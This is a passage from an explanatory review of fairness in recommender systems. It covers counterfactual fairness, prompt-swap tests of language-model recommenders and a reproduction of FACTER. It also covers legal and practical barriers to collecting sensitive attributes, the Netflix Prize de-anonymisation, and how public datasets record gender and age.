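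Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements are practically equivalent. Counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity under the common assumption that people's background factors are unrelated to their gender. If nobody's list would change with their gender, and women and men have the same mix of background factors, then women and men must get the same mix of lists. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a well-known case of university admissions. This implication makes it possible to refute counterfactual fairness with ordinary data. If the assumption holds and the lists of women and men differ by more than chance, the recommender is not counterfactually fair.

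The other half is the claim that any system with demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter take the system's output for a person and declare it the estimate of her background factor U. The new predictor returns U, which by definition doesn't depend on gender, so changing her gender doesn't change the prediction.

Silva objects that calling a computed number a background factor doesn't mean it would have stayed the same in the imagined world. For example, suppose a recommender gives crime films to half of 100 women and half of 100 men, and romances to the rest. Demographic parity holds exactly. But suppose also that each person would have got the other kind of film if their gender had been different. The system then violates counterfactual fairness for all 200 people, even though their lists look the same as they would in a system that violates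 it for nobody.

Silva is right that the definition refers to a causal model of the world, not one invented to suit the predictor. But Rosenblatt and Witter state that they consider the case where the analyst may choose the causal model, and their result is a useful warning about that case. Data cannot single out one causal model, so a developer has considerable freedom to choose one under which the product passes.

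Li and colleagues' filter is meant to make embeddings independent of sensitive attributes. If it succeeds, and everyone has the same candidate items, it produces demographic parity, but the stronger claim that each user's recommendations would stay the same if their attributes were different remains untested. This also undercuts one of their arguments for counterfactual fairness. They prefer it to rules that force equal admission rates on all genders, because women and men may want different things, but their own method forces the same mix of recommendations on all genders.

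In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of male applicants to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of female applicants. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Overall, admissions violated demographic parity, and therefore counterfactual fairness if nothing confounds the comparison. Whether they were unfair depends on whether the influence of sex on the choice of department should count. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the definition that exempt such causal paths. A recommender raises the same issue when a woman gets more romances because she has watched more romances. Many users would be annoyed if a film service corrected for that, which is a good reason to let them choose. The case for a correction is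 stronger on a job board, where past clicks may reflect past discrimination.

### The same list for everyone

A recommender can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still serve some users much better than others. Suppose a film service shows the same ten popular films to all 100 of its users. P@10 is 0.6 for the 80 users whose tastes the list suits and 0.1 for the other 20.

If no user attribute influences a recommender's list, nobody's recommendations would change with their gender, age or any other attribute, and a classifier that saw only the list could do no better than guess these attributes. The quality of recommendations can still differ between users. For example, 80 users might get six good suggestions out of ten while another 20 get one, which gives an average of 0.5 and a Gini index of 0.16. If the 20 are scattered across all groups, this is inequality between individuals. If they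 are the service's only users over 60, the gap between age groups is 0.5, but the recommender is still counterfactually fair with respect to age because age affects what people like, not what they are shown.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that as λ grows without limit, the filter can end up giving every user the same output, which hides the attributes perfectly but destroys all the information needed for good recommendations. Silva makes the same point about prediction in general, noting that a coin flip is counterfactually fair. The definition limits what may influence a list but does not require the list to be good, so a developer who uses it also needs to measure how effective the recommendations are for each user.

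### Changing the gender in a prompt

Language models allow a different kind of test because a user's attributes can appear as words in the prompt. A researcher can request films for a female teacher with a certain viewing history, repeat the request with "female" changed to "male", and compare the two lists. FaiRLLM (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, measured how much ChatGPT's song and film recommendations for a fan of a given artist or director changed when the request included a sensitive attribute.

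FACTER, which Fayyazi and colleagues published in 2025, tries to reduce such differences by monitoring a language model's recommendations, without access to the model's internals. It gives each recommendation a score that rises with its distance from what the user chose and from what the model recommended to similar users with different attributes. It counts any score above a threshold as a violation. When the same pattern recurs, such as recommending romances to women, FACTER adds to the prompt an instruction to avoid it. It also raises the threshold after every violation.

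Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (June 2026) published a reproduction study, *Reproducing FACTER*, using MovieLens 1M, a collection of Amazon film reviews and three small language models from 2023 and 2024. To measure the effect of a swap, they kept each user's history, flipped the gender, and drew a new age band and occupation. They then computed the distance in meaning between the old and new recommendations, where 0 means no change. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B without and with FACTER.

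| | MovieLens 1M | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after a swap, original study | 0.742 → 0.591 | 0.814 → 0.634 |
| Distance after a swap, reproduction | 0.667 → 0.702 | 0.879 → 0.922 |
| Violations in the reproduction, fixed threshold | 42.7 → 35.3 | 107.7 → 110.7 |
| Violations in the reproduction with FACTER, rising threshold | 9.0 | 3.0 |

FACTER made recommendations more stable in the original study but slightly less stable in the reproduction by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues. In the reproduction, the number of violations fell sharply only when they were counted against FACTER's rising threshold, which accounted for most of the apparent improvement. With FACTER's settings, a threshold of 1.0 and a violation of 1.5 give a new threshold of 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.025, so the next recommendation can be a little worse without counting as a violation.

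The reproduction does not prove that the original results were wrong. It relied on guesses about details missing from the paper and code, and its recommendations were far less accurate, with an NDCG of 0.029 on MovieLens against 0.445 in the original. When the model ranked 40 given films instead of naming any film, NDCG rose to 0.438, but FACTER still did not clearly reduce the distance after a swap, and a fixed instruction to be fair did about as well.

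The Amazon data contain no demographics, so Miró López-Feliu and colleagues gave each reviewer a gender, age band and occupation drawn at random from the MovieLens distribution. The results therefore can't show how Amazon's female and male customers fare, because the reviewers labelled "female" are a random sample of all reviewers. Swapping the invented labels can still test whether a model reacts to the word "female". They accordingly describe their Amazon results as a measure of stability under artificial changes, not of demographic fairness.

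A prompt swap holds the history fixed, so it would not test counterfactual fairness even with real labels. Suppose Anna's seven clicks stay the same and only her stated gender changes. The first recommender ignores gender, so it returns the same list and passes, although it is counterfactually unfair. The second stops subtracting 3, uses a count of 7 instead of 4, and moves part-time jobs to the top, so it fails the test despite being counterfactually fair. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues warn against confusing a change to one person's attribute with a comparison of two people who have the same record but different attributes.

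Swapping the stated attribute shows whether the system recommends something different because of it. This is roughly what Zhang and Kuhn measured on Chinese job boards with their paired profiles. A swap cannot detect a model that ignores the stated gender and infers gender from the user's history, and it is of little relevance to a service whose prompts never mention gender. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a researcher should also repeat the unchanged prompt, because two lists can differ without any swap. A difference between two lists also doesn't show which is better.

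### Can gender be switched at all?

Several critics think the imagined world is incoherent, however good the causal model is. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) disputes the idea of detecting discrimination by changing the race of otherwise identical people. She accepts that researchers can work around the practical difficulty, for example by changing the name on a job application. But she objects that race is a social status built up over centuries, rather than a detachable trait like a name or a skin colour. It affects how others interpret everything else about a person, so two people who differ "only" in race are not otherwise identical.

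Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex and to causal diagrams. These diagrams treat sex as separate from its effects, such as career goals, and assume that each link can change while the rest stay the same. They compare this with treating being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be something different. Likewise, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so it makes no sense to hold one fixed and alter the other.

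In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) add that an analyst has to decide what race or gender is before changing it. In their view, the procedure fits easily only with the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they call scientifically outdated. They also doubt that anyone can choose objectively which imagined world is most similar to ours. They want designers to state what they take the category to be, who they consulted about it and why they kept other characteristics fixed, but they don't propose banning the method.

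Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. One is a change in how others perceive the person's race, which an experimenter can bring about by altering a name. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race to alter. Silva denies that the complexity of race means no aspect of it can be a cause. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race has since become the predominant view in causal research. They examine whether this definition captures discrimination.

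For recommenders, the reply based on perception works well if the question is only whether changing a signal of gender changes the recommendations. A recommender has only stored data about a user, so the closest equivalent to perceived gender is a profile field, a word in a prompt or a pattern in an embedding. An engineer can change any of these and observe whether the list changes, whichever theory of gender is correct. The critics could still dispute whether a change in the list amounts to discrimination.

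The reply does not help with the full definition, which requires the history a user would have had with a different gender. The difficulty is especially clear with age. A 60-year-old's record may include films she first saw as a teenager in the 1980s, and a 25-year-old version of her could not have that history. Somebody has to decide which of those films the younger version would still have watched, because interaction records don't contain that information.

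## Why are users' sensitive attributes so often unknown?

Researchers need to know users' genders to compare the average scores of women and men or to train a filter that hides gender. How often such information is available depends on the attribute and on who needs it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations. Most had tried to test products for bias or knew the rules on using personal data for such tests. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier.

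But nearly every company that collected its own data did have users' gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few interviewees outside employment, healthcare and some financial services could get data on race, though, so most did not test for racial bias at all. External consultants and companies that sell software to other companies generally had very little sensitive data of any kind.

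The study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common each one is, because the interviewees were not a random sample. Most worked for technology companies, 80 percent worked in the US, and Andrus and colleagues found some of them through their own professional networks. Companies where nobody looks for bias would have had few people to interview.

Users' sensitive attributes can be unknown to outside researchers only, or to the service as well. For example, a music service may know its listeners' ages, while an academic with a public copy of its log does not. The service itself often doesn't know users' ethnicity, religion or health.

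### A recommender works without them

A nearest-neighbour method can predict a user's rating without her gender or ethnicity, so a service has little commercial reason to ask for them. Asking is also harder to justify, because European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Since recommendation doesn't need these attributes, anyone who wants them for a fairness test has to argue for that purpose separately.

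Andrus and colleagues found that this principle guided legal and privacy teams even at US companies. One interviewee described long discussions with policy and legal staff about whether the need to measure something outweighed users' privacy concerns, and many recalled requests for data that were turned down because the data was not judged necessary. Others had to show that better data would help the company meet its performance targets. Fairness work often had no effect on those targets, and a team that could not justify the work in another way might have to abandon it.

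Asking existing users is also awkward. A consultant to platform companies doubted that any company would risk showing millions of people a pop-up asking for their gender identity.

### Users who decline or give false answers

Users have little reason to disclose sensitive attributes and may worry about how the information will be used. One social media team that wanted to make its search results more diverse asked users whether they would share more demographic information. The consensus was no, and one worry was "then what are you not showing me?" This worry is reasonable for a recommender system, since the information could change what it recommends. An interviewee in US finance said that response rates to optional surveys were so low that the company used the answers only to check data from other sources.

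A low response rate is a bigger problem if the people who answer get different service from those who don't. Suppose a job board has 1,000 users from an ethnic minority. Half of them have a P@10 of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, for an average of 0.2, while the majority's average is 0.26. The board asks everyone for their ethnicity. Among the minority users, 20 percent of the well-served half answer, but only 5 percent of the badly served half do, because they trust the board less. The minority users who answer are therefore 100 people with a P@10 of 0.3 and 25 with 0.1, and their average is 0.26. If the majority's answers are representative, the board measures a gap of zero instead of the true 0.06.

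Some people give false answers, especially about their age, because many services have a minimum age. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had registered as adults. Random errors usually make groups look more alike. If a service has equal numbers of women and men, and one in ten of each records the other gender, the measured gap between the two groups is on average 80 percent of the real one.

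Even when users are honest, their data can be hard to interpret. A product manager told Andrus and colleagues that "unknown" gender on the manager's platform covered both people who had declined to answer and people who had never filled in the field.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits organisations from using certain kinds of data unless an exception applies. The list covers data revealing:

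- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

Article 9 also covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not cover gender or age. These are still personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to hold them, but not one of Article 9's exceptions.

ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes special-category data from the characteristics protected by equality law. Sex and age are protected characteristics but not special-category data. A European service can therefore test for sex discrimination with fairly ordinary data, but it needs special permission to hold the data it would need to test for racial discrimination.

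The GDPR's exceptions for special-category data include explicit consent, scientific research and statistics under certain conditions, and substantial public interest where a law provides for it. Few of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees thought the GDPR made collection impossible. Their companies mostly avoided collecting such data on a large scale because it was risky.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a further legal basis, specifically for detecting and correcting bias. At first it covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, which develop systems for the uses that the Act regulates most strictly. Those uses include recruitment, which covers placing targeted job advertisements, but not recommending films.

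This changed in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It replaced Article 10(5) with the broader Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble justifies the extension on the grounds that these other systems and models can cause similar harm, for example when a biased tool scores applications for public permits.

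The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. The organisation must limit access to the data, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and prevent other parties from accessing it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it had no alternative to using the data.

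For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A job board could probably argue that its bias meets this condition. A film service that works badly for one ethnic group would find it harder, because it is not clear that irrelevant film recommendations have any of these effects. The extension is also only a permission, so it does not oblige a film service to look for bias.

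The European Commission's original proposal worried the EU's data protection authorities. In January 2026 they recommended that such data still be used only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review. The final agreement restored the strict necessity standard, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. But the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists special-category data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards.

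A separate omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably adopt its position in February 2027.

### Required for mortgages, restricted for other loans

US law contains a sharper contrast. In *Awareness in Practice*, Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) studied the rules and practices on collecting sensitive attributes in credit, employment and healthcare. The table shows what they reported for credit and employment, and for the platforms they compared with these fields.

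| Field | Collecting attributes such as race and sex |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | Lenders must collect and report them |
| Other consumer loans | Largely prohibited, with an exception for lenders testing themselves for discrimination |
| Employment | Many large employers must collect them from applicants and staff |
| Job boards, social networks, rental sites | Companies rarely receive clear guidance |

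The rules for the two kinds of loan differ more because of history than principle. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, when lenders required unmarried women to have a male co-signer. Regulators feared that lenders who collected more information about applicants would use it to discriminate, so the rules ban most collection. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act followed a year later, in response to lenders withdrawing from older urban neighbourhoods. It first required lenders to report geographic data, and later amendments added borrowers' race, gender and income.

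The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules for consumer credit, twice considered letting lenders voluntarily collect data on applicants' sensitive attributes. Supporters pointed out that collecting such data in the mortgage market had not led to the feared discrimination. Lenders replied that collection would cost money and that the questions might deter minority applicants. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the data might also have exposed discrimination by the lenders. The Federal Reserve kept the ban in 2003, partly because voluntary collection could produce incomplete and inconsistent data.

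The ban makes discrimination harder to put right as well as harder to find. In 2013 US authorities found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The consumer finance regulator had no record of which borrowers were minorities, so it had to estimate race from surnames and addresses to decide whom to compensate. Some white borrowers received cheques by mistake.

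Recommender systems mostly fall into the last row of the table. An employer that advertises on a job board may have to record the race and sex of its applicants, while the board that decided who saw the advertisement has no clear instructions on whether to record them. Many people may be missing from the employer's data because they never saw the advertisement.

### Not wanting to find out

Where rules are unclear, a company may be safer not knowing its users' sensitive attributes. Several of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees feared that if they found a disparity without a plan to fix it, the finding could be used against the company in court. One described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come up in litigation. Another, in finance, said that collecting demographic data more reliably could increase the institution's liability.

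US credit rules give some protection to lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Government agencies generally cannot obtain the results for their investigations, but a lender that finds a likely violation must look for the cause. Bogen and colleagues describe no similar protection for recommender platforms.

Companies also worry about how asking users about race would look. One manager expected the public to ask why a company already in trouble over data wanted to know whether they were black or white, and said that this put the question "off the table". But interviewees also reported that when the public had already noticed bias in a service, their companies began limited data collection because doing nothing had become riskier.

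### The Netflix Prize

Even a company that knows its users' sensitive attributes and wants to help researchers has reasons not to publish them. On 2 October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict its customers' ratings. It released 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 subscribers, replacing their names with random numbers. The release contained no gender or age, and Netflix told the public that it had removed all information that could identify customers.

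Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was not enough. They imagined an attacker who knows a few films that someone has watched, perhaps from a conversation at work, and roughly when the person rated them. The attack has three steps:

1. Compare what the attacker knows with every record in the dataset, and give each record a score for how well it matches.
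2. Give rare films more weight. A match on a film that 100 subscribers rated counts 2.5 times as much as a match on one that 100,000 rated.
3. Accept the best-matching record only if its score beats the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

To test the method, they took records from the dataset and gave the algorithm a few entries from each, with deliberate errors.

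| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, of which two may be wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most-rated, of which two may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

The attack works because almost nobody's record closely resembles anyone else's. The distinctive combinations of films that identify people also carry information about their tastes, so altering the data enough to hide individuals would make it less useful for training recommenders.

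Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the method on a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, where people post ratings publicly, often under their real names. They identified two of them in the Netflix data. The best matches for these two users scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the others the gap was no more than 2. The sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

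The researchers used the private ratings of one of the two users to infer his political views and to guess at his religion and his attitude to films with gay themes. These inferences are much less certain than the match itself. A low rating for a film about gay characters may only mean that he found the film dull. But someone could still use a wrong inference to embarrass him.

Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009 and announced a second contest, with data that would include subscribers' ages, genders and postcodes. That December several subscribers sued, including a woman who said that the data released for the first contest could expose her as a lesbian. The US Federal Trade Commission also raised privacy concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest.

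The second release would probably have been far better for comparing age and gender groups than MovieLens 1M, which has about 6,000 users. It would also have been a greater privacy risk than the first release, because knowing a subscriber's gender alone would have roughly halved the number of records an attacker had to consider, and knowing their postcode would have eliminated most of the rest. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, still describes privacy as a legitimate obstacle to releasing datasets.

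Linking records can also help fairness researchers. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) used 1.6 million Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records, which gave them the gender, race and age of people who may never have told Twitter these details. The technique resembles the one that exposed the Netflix subscribers, although the Twitter accounts were not supposed to be anonymous.

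### Does collecting the data protect people or expose them?

Those who favour collection argue that nobody can correct a disparity they cannot see. Bogen and colleagues quote a 2003 analysis of US healthcare, which concluded that having data on race does not guarantee action against disparities, but that lacking it practically guarantees inaction. Their best example of success is the mortgage market, where lenders began reporting borrowers' race, community groups used the figures to pressure them, and lending to minority neighbourhoods rose significantly. Bogen and colleagues admit that the reporting may only have documented a change already under way.

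Opponents of collecting sensitive data say that a leak or misuse would do the most harm to the same people a fairness test is meant to protect. In some countries, a list of a dating service's gay users is far more dangerous than a list of its straight users. Andrus and colleagues take this concern seriously and state that they are not proposing simply to make sensitive data easier to collect. They also report doubts about whether a company should assign people to racial categories at all.

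The mortgage evidence only partly answers the objection. A bank employee who meets an applicant can usually guess the applicant's race, so recording it adds little to what the bank could already use to discriminate, whereas a website that has never seen its users learns something new when it asks. But the Netflix case suggests that users can be at risk even if a service doesn't ask, because the released data contained no sensitive attributes and still gave clues to one man's politics. Adding ethnicity to detailed viewing histories may therefore increase the risk less than it first appears.

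Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can link the attribute to a particular person. A fairness test needs only group averages, so an organisation might obtain them without building a list of who belongs to which group.

### Measuring groups without identifying their members

The simplest approach is to ask users to disclose their attributes voluntarily for a stated purpose. A healthcare professional told Andrus and colleagues that their organisation thinks of this as "data donation", like giving blood. This approach respects people's choices, and explaining the purpose may persuade more of them to answer. But if the badly served users in the job-board example still distrust the service, the bias remains.

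Another approach is to separate the people who hold the attributes from those who build the system. Some US financial institutions do this internally. A compliance team with special access to data tests each finished model and sends it back if it appears discriminatory, while the engineers never see applicants' race. This makes it harder for the engineers to cheat the test, but they learn little about why a model failed.

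A trusted third party goes further by keeping the attributes outside the company. Airbnb has used a version of this in the US since 2020. A contractor looks at guests' profile photographs and first names and records the race that a host would probably perceive. It returns these labels under codes that do not identify the guests, and Airbnb combines them with booking results stripped of identifying details. Analysts can then compare groups without seeing any named guest's label. Airbnb reported that in 2021 guests perceived as black succeeded in 91.4 percent of booking attempts, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as white.

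Perceived race suits that test because hosts react to what they see. A recommender has no photograph of a user unless someone supplies one, so self-reported race would usually be more relevant.

Users can also add noise to their answers before anyone else sees them. In randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, each person flips a coin in private. On heads, she reports her true gender. On tails, she flips again and reports "woman" for heads and "man" for tails. A woman therefore reports "woman" with probability 0.75 and a man does so with probability 0.25, so no single answer proves the person's gender.

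Group averages can still be estimated from the noisy reports. Suppose equal numbers of women and men use a service, and women have an average P@10 of 0.2 and men 0.3. Those who report "woman" are 75 percent women, so their expected average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225. Those who report "man" have an expected average of 0.275. The gap of 0.05 is half the real one, and since the analyst knows the coins' probabilities, she can double it to get 0.10.

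Doubling the gap also doubles the random error, so the analyst needs about four times as many users for the same precision. This would be a serious problem in small studies. With the 457 men and 163 women in the MovieLens 1M test, the smallest gap in NDCG that researchers could distinguish from noise would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.13, more than half of the average score. A platform with millions of users could easily tolerate the loss of precision, but it would have to store each person's first answer, because repeating the coin flips every month would eventually reveal the true one.

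European law complicates the use of outside parties. Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing special-category data that an organisation processes under that article. A European platform that wanted an independent body to hold its users' ethnicity data would therefore probably need another legal basis, such as explicit consent. If it relied on consent, it would again depend on how many users agreed.

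## What do public datasets record about gender and age?

A company can ask its own users for consent or hire a trusted contractor, but a researcher without a platform has to use published data, mostly a few logs of films and music. The film data come from MovieLens, a recommender run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. The music data come from Last.fm, a site that stores its members' listening records. Celma (2010) published the play counts known as Last.fm 360K. Schedl (2017), in *Investigating country-specific music preferences and music recommendation algorithms with the LFM-1b dataset*, described a larger log, and Schedl, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *LFM-2b*, extended it to March 2020. JobRec, from a 2012 competition, is the only one of these datasets about jobs.

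The percentages show how many users have a recorded value.

| Dataset | Users | Size | Gender | Age | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 100,000 ratings | Male, female (100%) | In years (100%) | Yes |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 1,000,209 ratings | Male, female (100%) | Seven bands (100%) | Yes |
| MovieLens 10M | 71,567 | 10,000,054 ratings | None | None | Yes |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 20,000,263 ratings | None | None | Yes |
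| MovieLens 32M | 200,948 | 32,000,204 ratings | None | None | Yes |
| Last.fm 360K | 359,347 | 17.6 million user–artist play counts | Male, female (91%) | In years (80%) | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| LFM-1b | 120,322 | 1.09 billion plays | Male, female (46%) | In years (38%) | Withdrawn |
| LFM-2b | 120,322 | 2.01 billion plays | Male, female, neutral (some users) | In years (some users) | Withdrawn |
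| JobRec | About 321,000 | 1.6 million applications | None | None, but has years of experience | Yes, on Kaggle |

Schedl writes that 53.6 percent of LFM-1b users gave their gender, but his table shows that 53.6 percent did not. The 39,969 men and 15,802 women make up 46.4 percent of the users.

### The larger MovieLens releases have no attributes

The larger MovieLens datasets, starting with the 10M release, do not include user demographics. The newest, the 32M release, runs to October 2023 and identifies each user only by a number. The largest MovieLens dataset that records gender has 3 percent as many users as the 32M release.

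This makes small gaps much harder to detect. Suppose individual NDCG scores vary as much as in *Stairway to Fairness*, with a standard deviation of 0.33, and 28 percent of users are women. With all 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M, a researcher could distinguish a gender gap of about 0.02 from noise. With the 200,948 users of the 32M release, a researcher could detect a gap of about 0.003 if it recorded users' gender.

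Amazon's product reviews, another common source, have no demographics either, so the FACTER reproduction had to invent them. Rampisela and colleagues' 2026 study of attribute-free measures used MovieLens 10M and 20M, a small Last.fm dataset, and QK-video, a log from the Chinese company Tencent. QK-video is part of the Tenrec collection, which has gender and age columns, but the study did not need them.

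Datasets can also become unavailable. Schedl and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Last.fm's terms of service gave them a licence to publish LFM-2b. Johannes Kepler University now states on its *LFM-2b Dataset* and *LFM-1b Dataset* pages that the data are no longer available because of licence issues. For *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues used a version of LFM-1b supplied with RecBole, a software library for recommender research. Researchers who want to check their results can no longer get the original log from the university.

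### Users who did not answer

*The Music Listening Histories Dataset (MLHD)*, a McGill University paper on another collection of Last.fm data, reports that Last.fm asks people for their year of birth, gender and country when they register. Many people leave these fields blank, and some give false answers. In LFM-1b, 165 users have a recorded age of six or less and 149 claim to be at least 100. These are only 0.26 percent of all users, but less extreme false ages, such as a 14-year-old claiming to be 19, are harder to spot.

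GroupLens removed users with incomplete demographics from the MovieLens 100K dataset before releasing it, and the 1M dataset includes only users who gave some demographic information. The 100 percent figures for MovieLens therefore don't show that its users were more willing to answer. GroupLens did not check the answers in the 1M dataset.

In the Last.fm 360K dataset, users who did not answer differ from those who did. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* divided the dataset's users into seven equal groups by how much they listened. The table shows how many users of each kind were in the groups that listened least and most.

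| | Least active seventh | Most active seventh |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |
| Gender missing | 20% | 11% |
| Aged 19–20 | 8% | 18% |
| Aged 34 or over | 24% | 9% |
| Age missing | 21% | 10% |

The study also found that amount of listening predicted recommendation quality better than any demographic attribute. Users with missing values therefore probably get worse recommendations on average. The researchers left these users out of the significance tests to compare only people who had given the attribute. This is reasonable, but it means the gender result describes only the 91 percent who gave their gender.

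Dropping users can hide a gender gap even when everyone has given their gender. Suppose a music service has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men are light listeners. Light listeners have an NDCG of 0.2, and regular listeners have 0.5. A researcher who also wants to study age drops everyone whose age is missing, which removes 80 percent of the light listeners and 20 percent of the regular ones.

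| | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.090 |
| Users who gave their age | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.035 |
| Users who did not | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.126 |

The gap has shrunk by more than half because most of the badly served women are no longer in the data. If no light listener had given an age, the gap would have disappeared. Missing values can also exaggerate a gap. If the 100 male light listeners were the only people who withheld their age, the men's average would rise to 0.5 and the gap to 0.12.

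The researcher could have avoided the problem by dropping users only from the comparisons that need the missing attribute. She had everyone's gender, so she could have measured the gender gap on all 2,000 people. She could also have compared the users she dropped with those she kept. The log still has the dropped users' interaction records, so she would have seen a warning sign: their average effectiveness was 0.33, against 0.48 for the rest. Neither approach is possible for the people GroupLens removed from MovieLens 100K, because their interaction records were removed too.

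Such checks cannot show the gender of users who withheld it. In LFM-1b, most users withheld it, so the gap among the 46 percent who gave their gender may be quite different from the gap among all users.

### Gender in two categories

Most of these datasets record only two genders. LFM-2b also has a "neutral" code, separate from a missing value, but the code does not show how those users would describe themselves.

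In *Much Ado About Gender*, Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers on search engines and recommenders use gender. They searched four conferences and one journal for papers from 2017 to 2021 that contained gender-related words, and found 801. They excluded 203 workshop summaries and read the remaining 598. Of these, 73 had a gender variable, and another 57 proposed methods that could use gender but did not use it in their experiments.

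| Treatment of gender | Papers |
|---|---|
| Two categories, with no acknowledgement that others exist | 62 |
| A further category, or two categories with an acknowledgement | 11 |
| **All papers with a gender variable** | **73** |

The further categories were labels such as "unisex" or "mixed gender", mainly for things like clothing sizes. No paper had a category that affirmed a non-binary identity. The gender variable described users in 52 of the 73 papers. In the others, it described items, their creators or the people labelling data. One person did all the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, but counting the categories in a gender variable requires less judgement than most coding.

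In 53 papers, the gender labels were self-reported. Pinney and colleagues consider this the most ethical source, but point out that a form with only two options can still misrepresent the person filling it in. Fairness research has the same problem because it uses the same data as the rest of the field. Twenty-four of the 73 papers dealt with bias or fairness, including 8 of the 15 from 2021.

A form with only two gender options can hide poor service to non-binary users. Suppose a service has 490 women and 490 men with an average P@10 of 0.3, and 20 non-binary users with an average of 0.1. If half of the 20 choose each option, both recorded groups average 0.296 and the gap between them is 0. If all 20 leave the question blank and the researcher drops them, both groups average 0.3 and the gap is still 0.

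A third gender option on the form would help much more on a large platform than in MovieLens 1M. If 1 percent of the 620 test users in *Stairway to Fairness* had recorded another gender, that would be six people. Their average NDCG would typically be off by about 0.13 by chance alone, which is more than half the overall average of 0.23. On a service with a million users, the same 1 percent would be 10,000 people, and the typical error would be only 0.003.

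Pinney and colleagues advise against methods that work only for two categories, even when the data have only two, so that researchers can repeat the analysis when better data appear. Subtracting the men's average from the women's is one such method, but the range and the Gini index work for any number of groups. *Stairway to Fairness* excluded measures that require exactly two groups, although its gender data were binary.

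### Age in bands

Age has a natural order and many possible values, so a researcher who compares age groups first has to decide where to divide them. Take six invented users:

| Age | 22 | 24 | 27 | 33 | 48 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The scores stay the same wherever the researcher divides them, but the conclusion changes.

| Older group starts at | Younger average | Older average | Result |
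|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Younger users worse off by 0.15 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No gap |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.20 | Older users worse off by 0.18 |

The people in the middle of the age range get the best recommendations, which no division into two age groups can show. Three bands can show it: the averages are 0.25 for ages 18–24, 0.47 for 25–49 and 0.20 for 50 or over. But the middle band still groups the 27-year-old, who scores 0.3, with two people who score 0.5 and 0.6.

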